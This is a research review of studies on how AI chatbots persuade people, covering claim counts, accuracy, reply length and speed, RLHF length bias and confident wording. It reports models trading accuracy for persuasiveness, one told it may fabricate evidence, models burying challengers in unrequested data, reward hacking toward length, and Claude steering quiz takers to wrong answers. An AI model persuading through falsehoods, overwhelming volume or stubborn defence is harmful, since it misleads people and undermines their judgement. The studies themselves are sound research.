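In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues kept the model from using facts in some of its conversations about elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, short conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. The article, which covers both this work and the Science study, concludes that chatbots supplying facts persuade more than those relying on other methods, such as good stories.

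These experiments help check the results from the information prompt. If adding facts makes a model more persuasive and removing them makes it less so, the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one set of instructions. But a model that can't use facts has to fill its messages with something else, so the experiments compare facts with whatever replaces them. They also test only whether using facts matters at all, which gives little evidence about how much a twentieth claim adds to the first nineteen.

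The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made them more guarded than people who talk to a chatbot in a real campaign without knowing it is meant to persuade them.

### Strong arguments, weak arguments and dilution

In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo gave students a message in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive examination. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students believed the change would soon affect them, and others believed it would come only after they had left.

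Nine arguments persuaded students with nothing at stake more than three did, even when the arguments were weak. Wood and colleagues cite this result as support for the idea that length implies strength. Among students whom the examination would affect, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones. These students were apparently reading the arguments, and each additional weak one gave them another reason to reject the proposal.

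*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, found a similar division in how students responded to magazine advertisements. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments for a product and whether its endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who were highly involved with the product, while the celebrities made more difference to those who were less involved.

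These findings are difficult to apply to chatbots because a count of 22 claims doesn't show how many of them would pass Petty and Cacioppo's test for a strong message. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains that they defined strength by its effect. A message is strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. This definition works well for choosing experimental materials, but it doesn't identify what makes an argument strong.

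Adding weak arguments to strong ones can also make a case less persuasive. This effect, called dilution, occurs when people judge a case by something closer to the average strength of its arguments than to their total. Suppose two arguments each have a strength of 8 out of 10, and the persuader adds a third with a strength of 2. The total rises from 16 to 18, but the average falls from 8 to 6. Sivanathan and Kakkar showed a version of this in 2017 with drug advertisements. People who saw minor side effects listed with serious ones thought the drug was less dangerous than people who saw only the serious ones did.

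In a conversation, weak claims can dilute strong ones in another way, because the persuadee can choose which claim to answer. Someone who receives five strong claims and one weak one may spend the next turn arguing only about the weak one.

This research predicts that more claims will help when they are strong or people aren't examining them closely, and hurt when they are weak and people care enough to notice. The slightly negative correlation between the number of different arguments and persuasion in the UBC data would fit dilution, but it is too uncertain to count as support.

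In the Science study, more claims generally went with more persuasion, so dilution can't have outweighed the benefits of adding claims at the usual numbers. This may be because models are good at finding claims that sound relevant. It may also be because many participants had little at stake in an issue that a computer had assigned to them, and Petty and Cacioppo found that the number of claims in itself helped to persuade people in that position. The averages fit either explanation.

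### More claims, less accuracy

The checking software rated 81% of the claims in the Science study as accurate, meaning a score above 50 out of 100. Accuracy fell when models were instructed to provide more information. The table compares the commercial models' accuracy in the third experiment under the information prompt with their accuracy under the other seven prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
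|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
| | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

For every model, the information prompt increased the number of claims, reduced their accuracy and increased persuasion. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is weaker when comparing different models. Grok-3 made the most claims under both kinds of prompt, but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Persuadees also found its conversations less informative than those of the other two when all three followed the information prompt. More than half of Grok-3's claims under that prompt were inaccurate, so dilution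 is one possible reason, but Grok-3 also differs from the other models in many ways.

Training involved a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The reward model that made the Llama models more persuasive also reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions had a share about 12.5 points lower than the other.

False claims might be more persuasive because a model can invent exactly the evidence it needs. Or they might be a by-product, because a model told to supply many facts runs out of ones it can recall accurately and starts to make mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. They told one Llama model that it could fabricate evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information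 prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

A second analysis compared conditions with the same total number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments. Taken literally, the figures for the third experiment imply that an accurate claim added about 0.31 points and an inaccurate one added almost nothing. But these are correlations between conditions, and the models that made the most mistakes may have been less persuasive for other reasons.

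If mistakes are a by-product, a persuasive model can still be accurate. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o while making fewer claims and getting more of them right. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them measurably less persuasive. Current methods tend to trade accuracy for persuasiveness, but developers may be able to reduce this trade-off.

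The results also fit a more benign interpretation, defended by the psychologist Tom Stafford, that people change their minds because they respond to evidence. In these experiments, supplying facts worked better than appealing to moral values or telling stories, at least when a model did the persuading. This is some evidence against theories of political reasoning which hold that people mostly reject facts that conflict with their loyalties. If inaccurate claims add little, that also supports Stafford's interpretation, because it suggests that people are not simply counting claims.

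People can respond reasonably to evidence and still end up with false beliefs if the evidence is bad. Hackenburg and colleagues identified the 500 conversations whose settings should have made them most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. Multiplying these figures suggests that people in these conversations received about three times as many accurate claims as usual, but more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. Few people could check 22 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

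The errors may also favour one side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on the voter experiments, Vargiu and Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when instructed to be truthful, because they know more about some subjects than others. A set of claims can also mislead without containing any errors, since a persuader instructed to defend one position leaves out the evidence against it. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, argues that persuasion by evidence serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, but the people being persuaded in the Science study heard the case for only one.

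## Reply length, speed and the chance to argue back

The experiments in *Science* had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against people directly in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, then made some of the models write as briefly and slowly as people do. They released the paper in June and revised it in November under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

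### The human persuaders

Each conversation was about one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software matched persuadees with a model or a human persuader as they arrived, without telling them which. Every model had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the Science study.

Four kinds of people competed with the models. Random laypeople were users of Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. Selected laypeople also came from Prolific, but had finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which positions everyone would argue for, favoring those they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers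 came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
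| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Issues three weeks ahead, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In every group except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive members won between £250 and £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned an average bonus of just over £8 per conversation, based on how their results compared with the AI's. These incentives make lack of effort an unlikely explanation for the gap.

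Skill and preparation helped. The debaters moved opinion 3.6 points further than random laypeople, but the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the first two studies. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average.

The AI's lead was larger among persuadees who knew less about the issue. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. This pattern is expected if information drives the lead, because well-informed people have already heard more of what the AI tells them.

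### Coaching the debaters

For the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

Afterwards, the debaters wrote about 10 more words per message, an increase of 19%. They also made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. But the improvement on their own earlier results was only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may be due to chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first study and 4.1 in the second.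 (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because it pools the AI's results from all three studies.)

The small improvement is weak evidence about whether claims persuade. At the 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 more claims would add about half a point, too little for this study to detect. The debaters had learned what the AI did differently, but they could add only as many claims as they had time to type.

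### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first study, debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would take more than eight and a half minutes.

The platform's rules explain some of this difference. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. Debaters who had spent hours on research therefore had to write every message from scratch. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

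The second study limited the throughput of one group of AI persuaders, meaning the rate at which they produced text. The software delayed each reply by a random time that averaged about 92 seconds, and the researchers set a target of 51 words per reply.

Controlling the length was difficult. Some models consistently wrote more than the instructions asked for and others wrote less. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary use, where asking for concise answers shortens them by different amounts in different models. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with it by giving each model a new target every day:

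target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to the debaters' 51. The method matches only the averages, so individual replies could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

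With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The unlimited AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited one (2.8 to 5.5). The second comparison is the stronger evidence because both groups had AI persuaders and software randomly assigned persuadees to each. Something about writing long replies quickly caused the 4.2-point difference.

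The table compares the main groups. Some of the figures are approximate, because they come from the reported differences between groups.

| | Elite debaters | Coached debaters | Limited AI | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 54 | 61 | 51 | 294 |
| Claims per conversation | 3 | 4.6 | 12 | 37 |
| Persuasive effect (points) | 8.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

The AI kept most of its effect under the limits. A model writing 51 words at a time was still as persuasive as debating champions who had done about 16 hours of paid research and had a day of coaching. It was also about 5 points more persuasive than the random laypeople in the first study. High throughput can therefore explain the AI's lead over the best humans, but only part of its lead over ordinary people.

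### Claims or words

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets a model make more claims. The limits cut the average number of claims from about 37 to about 12. Dividing the 4.2 points by the 25 fewer claims gives 0.17 points per claim. This is well below the 2025 estimate of 0.30, but close to the 0.16 from the 2025 experiment in which models made the most claims. That fits the idea that each additional claim adds less than the one before.

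Persuadees' ratings of their conversation partner also fit this account. Limiting the AI lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each, and its ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment by 6.8 and 6.4 points. The limits therefore mostly affected how informative the conversation was, though they also made it less pleasant. As in the Science study, people may have given higher ratings partly because they had been persuaded.

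The third piece of evidence comes from averages for 13 groups of conversations, divided by type of human persuader and by AI model. The logarithm of the claim count accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between these groups (*R*² = 0.89). Thirteen groups is a small sample, but the relationship is strong even at the lower end of the confidence interval for *R*², which is about 0.67 to 0.97 by Fisher's transformation. *R*² is also 0.89 among the four human groups alone, but four pairs of unrelated numbers would fit a straight line at least that well about 6% of the time.

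Message length rose with the number of claims, as in the Science study, so length would probably correlate with persuasion too.

The limited AI tied with the coached debaters, which helps to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of length. Their replies were of similar length, but the AI made 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the number of claims were what mattered, going from 4.6 to 12 should have added about 3.6 points at the same rate. The measured difference was 0.0, and the upper end of its interval was 1.6. In this comparison, the number of words predicts the result better than the number of claims does.

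The tie can be reconciled with the claims account. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or made up for having fewer by reasoning well or judging the other person's mood. A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues allows for this. They estimated the difference between human and AI persuaders at an equal number of claims. When they left out the limited AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive (interval −3.0 to 1.1), so the claim count accounted for nearly all of the AI's lead. When they included it, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0), so people may have a slight advantage at equal claim counts, which the AI overcomes by making more claims.

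Longer replies also tend to be more persuasive when there is no time pressure. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, analysed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They paired 3,016 replies that had succeeded without any further exchange with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Of nine textual features, length was the strongest positive predictor of success, with an odds ratio of 1.46, where 1 means no relationship. Replies that contained links or introduced new material also did better, with odds ratios of about 1.15.

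The forum's readers could take as long as they liked, so speed can't explain this pattern. But the people who wrote the longer replies may also have known more or cared more about the subject. Experiments have trouble isolating length too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) notes in a review of earlier work that asking a model for a different persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and that limiting the length can make the model less persuasive.

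### Less room to argue back

Long, fast replies might also persuade by making it harder to object. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims over six or seven turns, or five to six per turn, and the persuadee had one reply to answer each set. Someone who disputes a figure about pension costs leaves the other four or five claims unanswered, and the next message adds several more. Debaters call this the Gish gallop. The limited AI made about two claims per turn and the coached debaters fewer than one, so their persuadees could answer nearly everything.

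Speed may also matter. The two sides took turns, so a quick reply didn't in itself add claims, but it did remove the minute and a half in which a persuadee facing a human could think of objections to the last message. However, a long wait can bore persuadees, who may then stop paying attention. The limits on the AI changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

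The evidence for the claims account fits this one nearly as well. An argument that nobody has answered seems strong, which would explain why the AI's ratings for strength of argument fell once people had time and space to reply. People persuaded because the claims informed them have learned something and have better grounds for their new view, whereas people persuaded because they couldn't keep up might have kept their old view in a slower conversation.

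Challenging a model in ordinary work can also produce more text to argue with. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* summarises a study of management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants tried to check a model's answers, it responded with persuasive tactics, including large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. According to the article, the harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. These findings don't show how often the extra text changed a consultant's mind.

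### Arguing less with a machine

People may also argue less because they see no point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade people of the opposite of their first opinion.

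People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino reports that they disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The persuader was a model in both groups, so a difference in how models and humans write can't explain this.

Tomaino proposes a two-step explanation. First, people think an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people put less effort into arguing when they believe it is impossible. Second, arguing strengthens the arguer's own view, because each rebuttal requires another reason for it. Someone who doesn't argue doesn't build up this resistance to persuasion.

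Three variations support the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message they couldn't answer. They then couldn't argue with either kind of partner, so the label made no difference.

*Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025) found the same belief in a commercial setting. In three experiments, people who had received an unfavourable decision from an AI were more likely to switch to a human decision-maker than people whose decision came from a human. They thought a human would be easier to win over.

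The result for single messages also helps explain why AI labels made no significant difference in the earlier experiment with policy messages, where participants couldn't reply either. Experiments by Tormala and Lu, which Stanford (2025) describes, are harder to reconcile with these results. People were more receptive to opposing messages that they believed came from an AI, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. People can be receptive to a message without changing their opinion, which may account for the difference.

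Studies of conversations about conspiracy theories contradict Tomaino's result more directly. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study by Boissin and colleagues in which talking to an AI weakened these beliefs whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers report that people changed their beliefs more if they thought the AI was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT.

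The choice of human partner could explain the conflict. Tomaino's participants thought the human was another participant, with no more authority on exercise than they had. People may enjoy arguing with an equal and defer to an expert. The subject could matter too, since preferring morning exercise is a matter of taste, while a conspiracy theory is a factual claim. The effect is therefore most likely to help an AI when the alternative is an ordinary person and the subject is a matter of opinion.

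In the test of throughput, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies may also have made people more willing to argue with it. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. When the AI wrote short replies slowly, its rating for seeming human rose by 7.5 points. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, this could partly explain how the limits reduced the AI's effect, even without any change in the number of claims. Counting the objections in each conversation would help to show whether this happened.

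### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned the people who had been the targets of persuasion. About 15% of the AI's original effect remained, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two studies and five months after it in the third.

The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, but people didn't necessarily forget them faster. If an effect of 7 or 8 points shrinks to 15% of its original size, about 1 point remains, which is difficult to distinguish from zero. The survey can't show whether the AI's influence lasts longer or was just larger to begin with. The researchers also hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, as they had the main experiments.

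The elaboration likelihood model predicts that views people reach by weighing arguments will last longer than views based on cues such as length. Such a large decline might therefore mean that few of the people persuaded had thought the matter through. It would also fit the explanation that people couldn't object quickly enough, since they later had months to think of the objections they had missed. But people also forget facts, and people in Britain hear plenty of arguments on the other side of a question like immigration. The decline is consistent with all of these explanations, so it doesn't favour any of them.

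### Why models write so much

Chatbots write long replies partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), raters tend to give longer answers higher ratings and often find complex answers hard to evaluate. The reward model learns this preference for length, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

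Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that RLHF relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement, according to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

Longer answers may still deserve some of their higher ratings. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of contests between answers, judged by another language model. The analysis separated the general quality of an answer from the amount of information in it, and concluded that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. If human raters choose for the same reason, training that rewards length also rewards packing answers with facts, which makes models persuasive even if nobody trains them to persuade.

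Reward models no longer all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one, but only 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81% when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was wordy, which is closer to a bias against length. But mathematics has short correct answers, and the models may behave differently when judging a conversation about immigration.

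Training can still easily make replies longer in general chat, but developers can improve a chatbot without making it wordier. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average reply of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A corrected method, which rescales the reward to account for length, kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on the same test questions from 77.2 to 92.8.

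Training only partly explains the 294-word replies in the 2026 comparison, because the researchers had also told the models to lead with information. In the last of the 2025 experiments, a similar instruction produced about five times as many claims as the basic prompt. With the basic prompt, the models made about as many claims as the coached debaters. The prompt probably contributed at least as much as training to the volume that gave the AI its lead.

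## Long words, complex sentences and confident wording

Shwartz suggested that long words may have made GPT-4 seem more authoritative. But an authoritative style can mean long words, text that is hard to read, or a writer who sounds certain, and these don't have to occur together. For example, "It never works" is short, easy to read and completely certain, while the summary of a medical trial may be difficult and full of doubt. These features may also affect persuasion differently, so researchers need to measure them separately.

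### Measuring word length, difficulty and certainty

LIWC's percentage of big words (seven or more letters) depends on the subject as well as the style, since insurance and immigration are hard to discuss without long words. LIWC's "analytic" score, which runs from 0 to 100, rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, adverbs and negations. A high score therefore indicates formal, impersonal prose, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is good.

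The most common measure of difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Researchers usually measure certainty by counting words from a list. Hedges weaken a claim ("maybe"), boosters strengthen it ("deeply") and maximizers make it absolute ("completely"). The result is normally a density, the number of listed words per 100 words of text.

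The table scores four versions of one invented sentence.

| Sentence | Big words | Grade | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will save money if you buy an electric car. | 10% | 3.7 | No marker |
| You might save money if you buy an electric car. | 10% | 3.7 | One hedge |
| You will absolutely save money if you buy an electric car. | 18% | 6.9 | One maximizer |
| Purchasing an electric vehicle will reduce your household transport expenditure. | 60% | 14.3 | No marker |

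The plain version has 10 words and 13 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.3 − 15.59 = 3.65. The elaborate version also has 10 words, but its 22 syllables raise the grade to 14.3, which is university level. The formula is meant for longer passages and exaggerates differences between single sentences. Replacing "will" with "might" makes the claim much weaker without changing the other two measures.

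The measures can still overlap. Adding "absolutely" raises all three because it is both a long word and a maximizer. Hedges are also hard to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that a reader of "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably think the writer is 30% or 70% confident.

### Complex wording as a sign of expertise

Many people believe that complicated language impresses readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates said they had used it to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

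Long words and complex sentences could make writing more persuasive for several reasons. Vocabulary correlates with intelligence, so long words are a genuine clue to a writer's ability. Readers also tend to assume that writers express themselves as simply as they can, so they may conclude that a difficult text contains difficult ideas. Someone who has struggled through a hard passage may even want to believe it was worth the effort.

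The evidence that long words and complex sentences impress readers is mostly correlational. Oppenheimer cites an analysis in which students who used more long words in their assignments tended to get better exam grades. This suggests that long words can indicate ability, but not that readers take them as a sign of it. The essay *academic jibberish* describes a 1988 study in which students, librarians and English lecturers rated passages for literary merit. All three groups tended to rate passages higher when they were harder to read. But admired authors may write harder prose and also be better in other ways, so the difficulty itself may not have raised the ratings.

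### When long words backfire

Oppenheimer tested the idea by changing the words while keeping the content the same. In one experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature. Some read the original, some read a complex version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and others read a milder version with a third of those replacements. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original averaged 0.67, the milder version −0.17 and the most complex version −2.1.

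The paper reports the difference between the three versions as significant, but its test statistic, *F*(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a *P* value of about 0.09. The downward trend from the simplest version to the most complex is just significant (*r* = −0.24).

Automatic replacement could have made the prose clumsy, and the students may have disliked the clumsiness rather than the long words. Oppenheimer therefore used the same method to simplify a sociology abstract, replacing words of nine or more letters with shorter ones. Ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale. Another experiment used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Students thought the author was more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether or not they knew that Descartes had written it.

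Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, or how easily people take in a text. He argues that readers think less of an author whose text is hard to read. A hard-to-read font, for example, lowered ratings of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. When the difficulty came from a printer low on toner, the ratings rose instead, from 4.0 to 5.0, apparently because the cause was obvious and readers overcompensated for it.

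These experiments had only 27 to 85 participants each, and several results are close to the threshold for significance. They also measured how intelligent the author seemed, not how persuasive the text was. Oppenheimer warns that the results concern needless complexity, and that a long word may help when it is the most precise one. This caveat matters for language models, which don't choose words by looking up the longest synonym. When GPT-4 told Ethan about the "longevity" of electric cars, it used a long word that fitted the sentence and that most adults know.

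Complex sentences seem to have little effect on belief. The University of Marburg's *New article on the syntactic complexity of truth judgements* (2024) summarises three online experiments in which people judged whether trivia statements were true. In two of them, complex sentences slowed people down but didn't change their judgements. In the third, people judged simple statements true slightly more often than complex ones.

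An early comparison of models and humans also gives little reason to think that harder text is more persuasive. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, analysed data from an experiment by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Participants rated their agreement with claims such as "Lab-grown meats should be allowed to be sold", read an argument by a human or by Claude 3 Opus, and rated their agreement again. Claude's arguments had more complex grammar and a more varied vocabulary, but were about as persuasive as the human ones.

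Carrasco-Farré expected text that takes less effort to read to be more persuasive, as some earlier research had found. Claude's tie with humans shows that a model can write in a more complex style than humans without persuading people more. It doesn't settle whether easier text is more persuasive, because Claude could have lost some readers by being harder to read and won others with better arguments. These were single messages of about 250 words, so the model had little chance to gain an advantage through volume.

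### Sounding certain

The case that confident wording persuades people is stronger than the case for long words. People who know the answer usually sound surer than people who are guessing, so trusting the more confident speaker is often sensible. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Pulford and colleagues in which people treated confidently stated opinions as more informative, an effect strong enough to sway a group.

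Linguists make a similar distinction between powerful and powerless language. Powerless language contains many hedges and hesitations, which listeners may take as signs that the speaker lacks knowledge or authority. But according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Hedging helps protect speakers from this. People also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, so a hedge doesn't always mean that the speaker is unsure.

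In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) experimentally varied how certain an AI sounded. They showed 304 Americans 24 statements each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100, read one AI response and rated the statement again. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Independently of this, it contained either one fact and one source or at least two of each, with statistics.

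Neutral responses moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. The disadvantage of hedging is well supported, since neutral responses did 5.8 points better than hedged ones in the regression, with a standard error of 1.2. The difference between neutral and emphatic responses is less certain, because it is only about 2.4 points and its standard error should also be around 1.2. More detail added an estimated 3.7 points.

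Neutral wording also roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides compared with hedged wording, but emphatic wording had no clear effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may provoke resistance.

Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", partly withdrew the AI's advice as well as softening its tone, so readers had good reason to ignore it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separates tone from content more cleanly by replacing individual words such as "might" with words such as "definitely" and checking that the texts stay the same length. However, it tests explanations of a model's reasoning, not persuasion.

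Wu and colleagues also found that the model's normal style contained no hedges, so they used it for the neutral responses. A model may therefore gain an advantage just by stating things plainly, without emphasis, while people write "I think" and "maybe".

### A quiz with money at stake

The best-known evidence that confident wording helps models out-persuade people comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). The researchers recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and randomly assigned 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

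The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were ordinary trivia, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. Others paired a real answer with an invented one. One of these asked whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" were a civilisation without writing. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

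Liu and colleagues measured compliance, the percentage of questions on which people chose the answer that the persuader wanted.

| Persuader argued for | Claude | Humans | Claude's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Incorrect answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

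Compliance overstates persuasive effect, because many people would have chosen the promoted answer anyway. The comparison group, who worked alone, got 70.2% of their answers right. People got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55.1% right when it argued for the incorrect ones. Claude's effects were therefore 12.2 points towards the truth and 15.1 points away from it, while human persuaders had an effect of 7.8 points in each direction.

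Claude's lead was less certain when it argued for correct answers, partly because easy questions left little room for improvement. After Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that over 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, the lead fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant.

They then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, adding questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the question types used in both studies. Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, not a significant difference. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when arguing for incorrect answers (34.7% against 28.2%).

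### Losing credibility over ten questions

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to around 4 on the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of the humans, and its lead shrank at a similar rate. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

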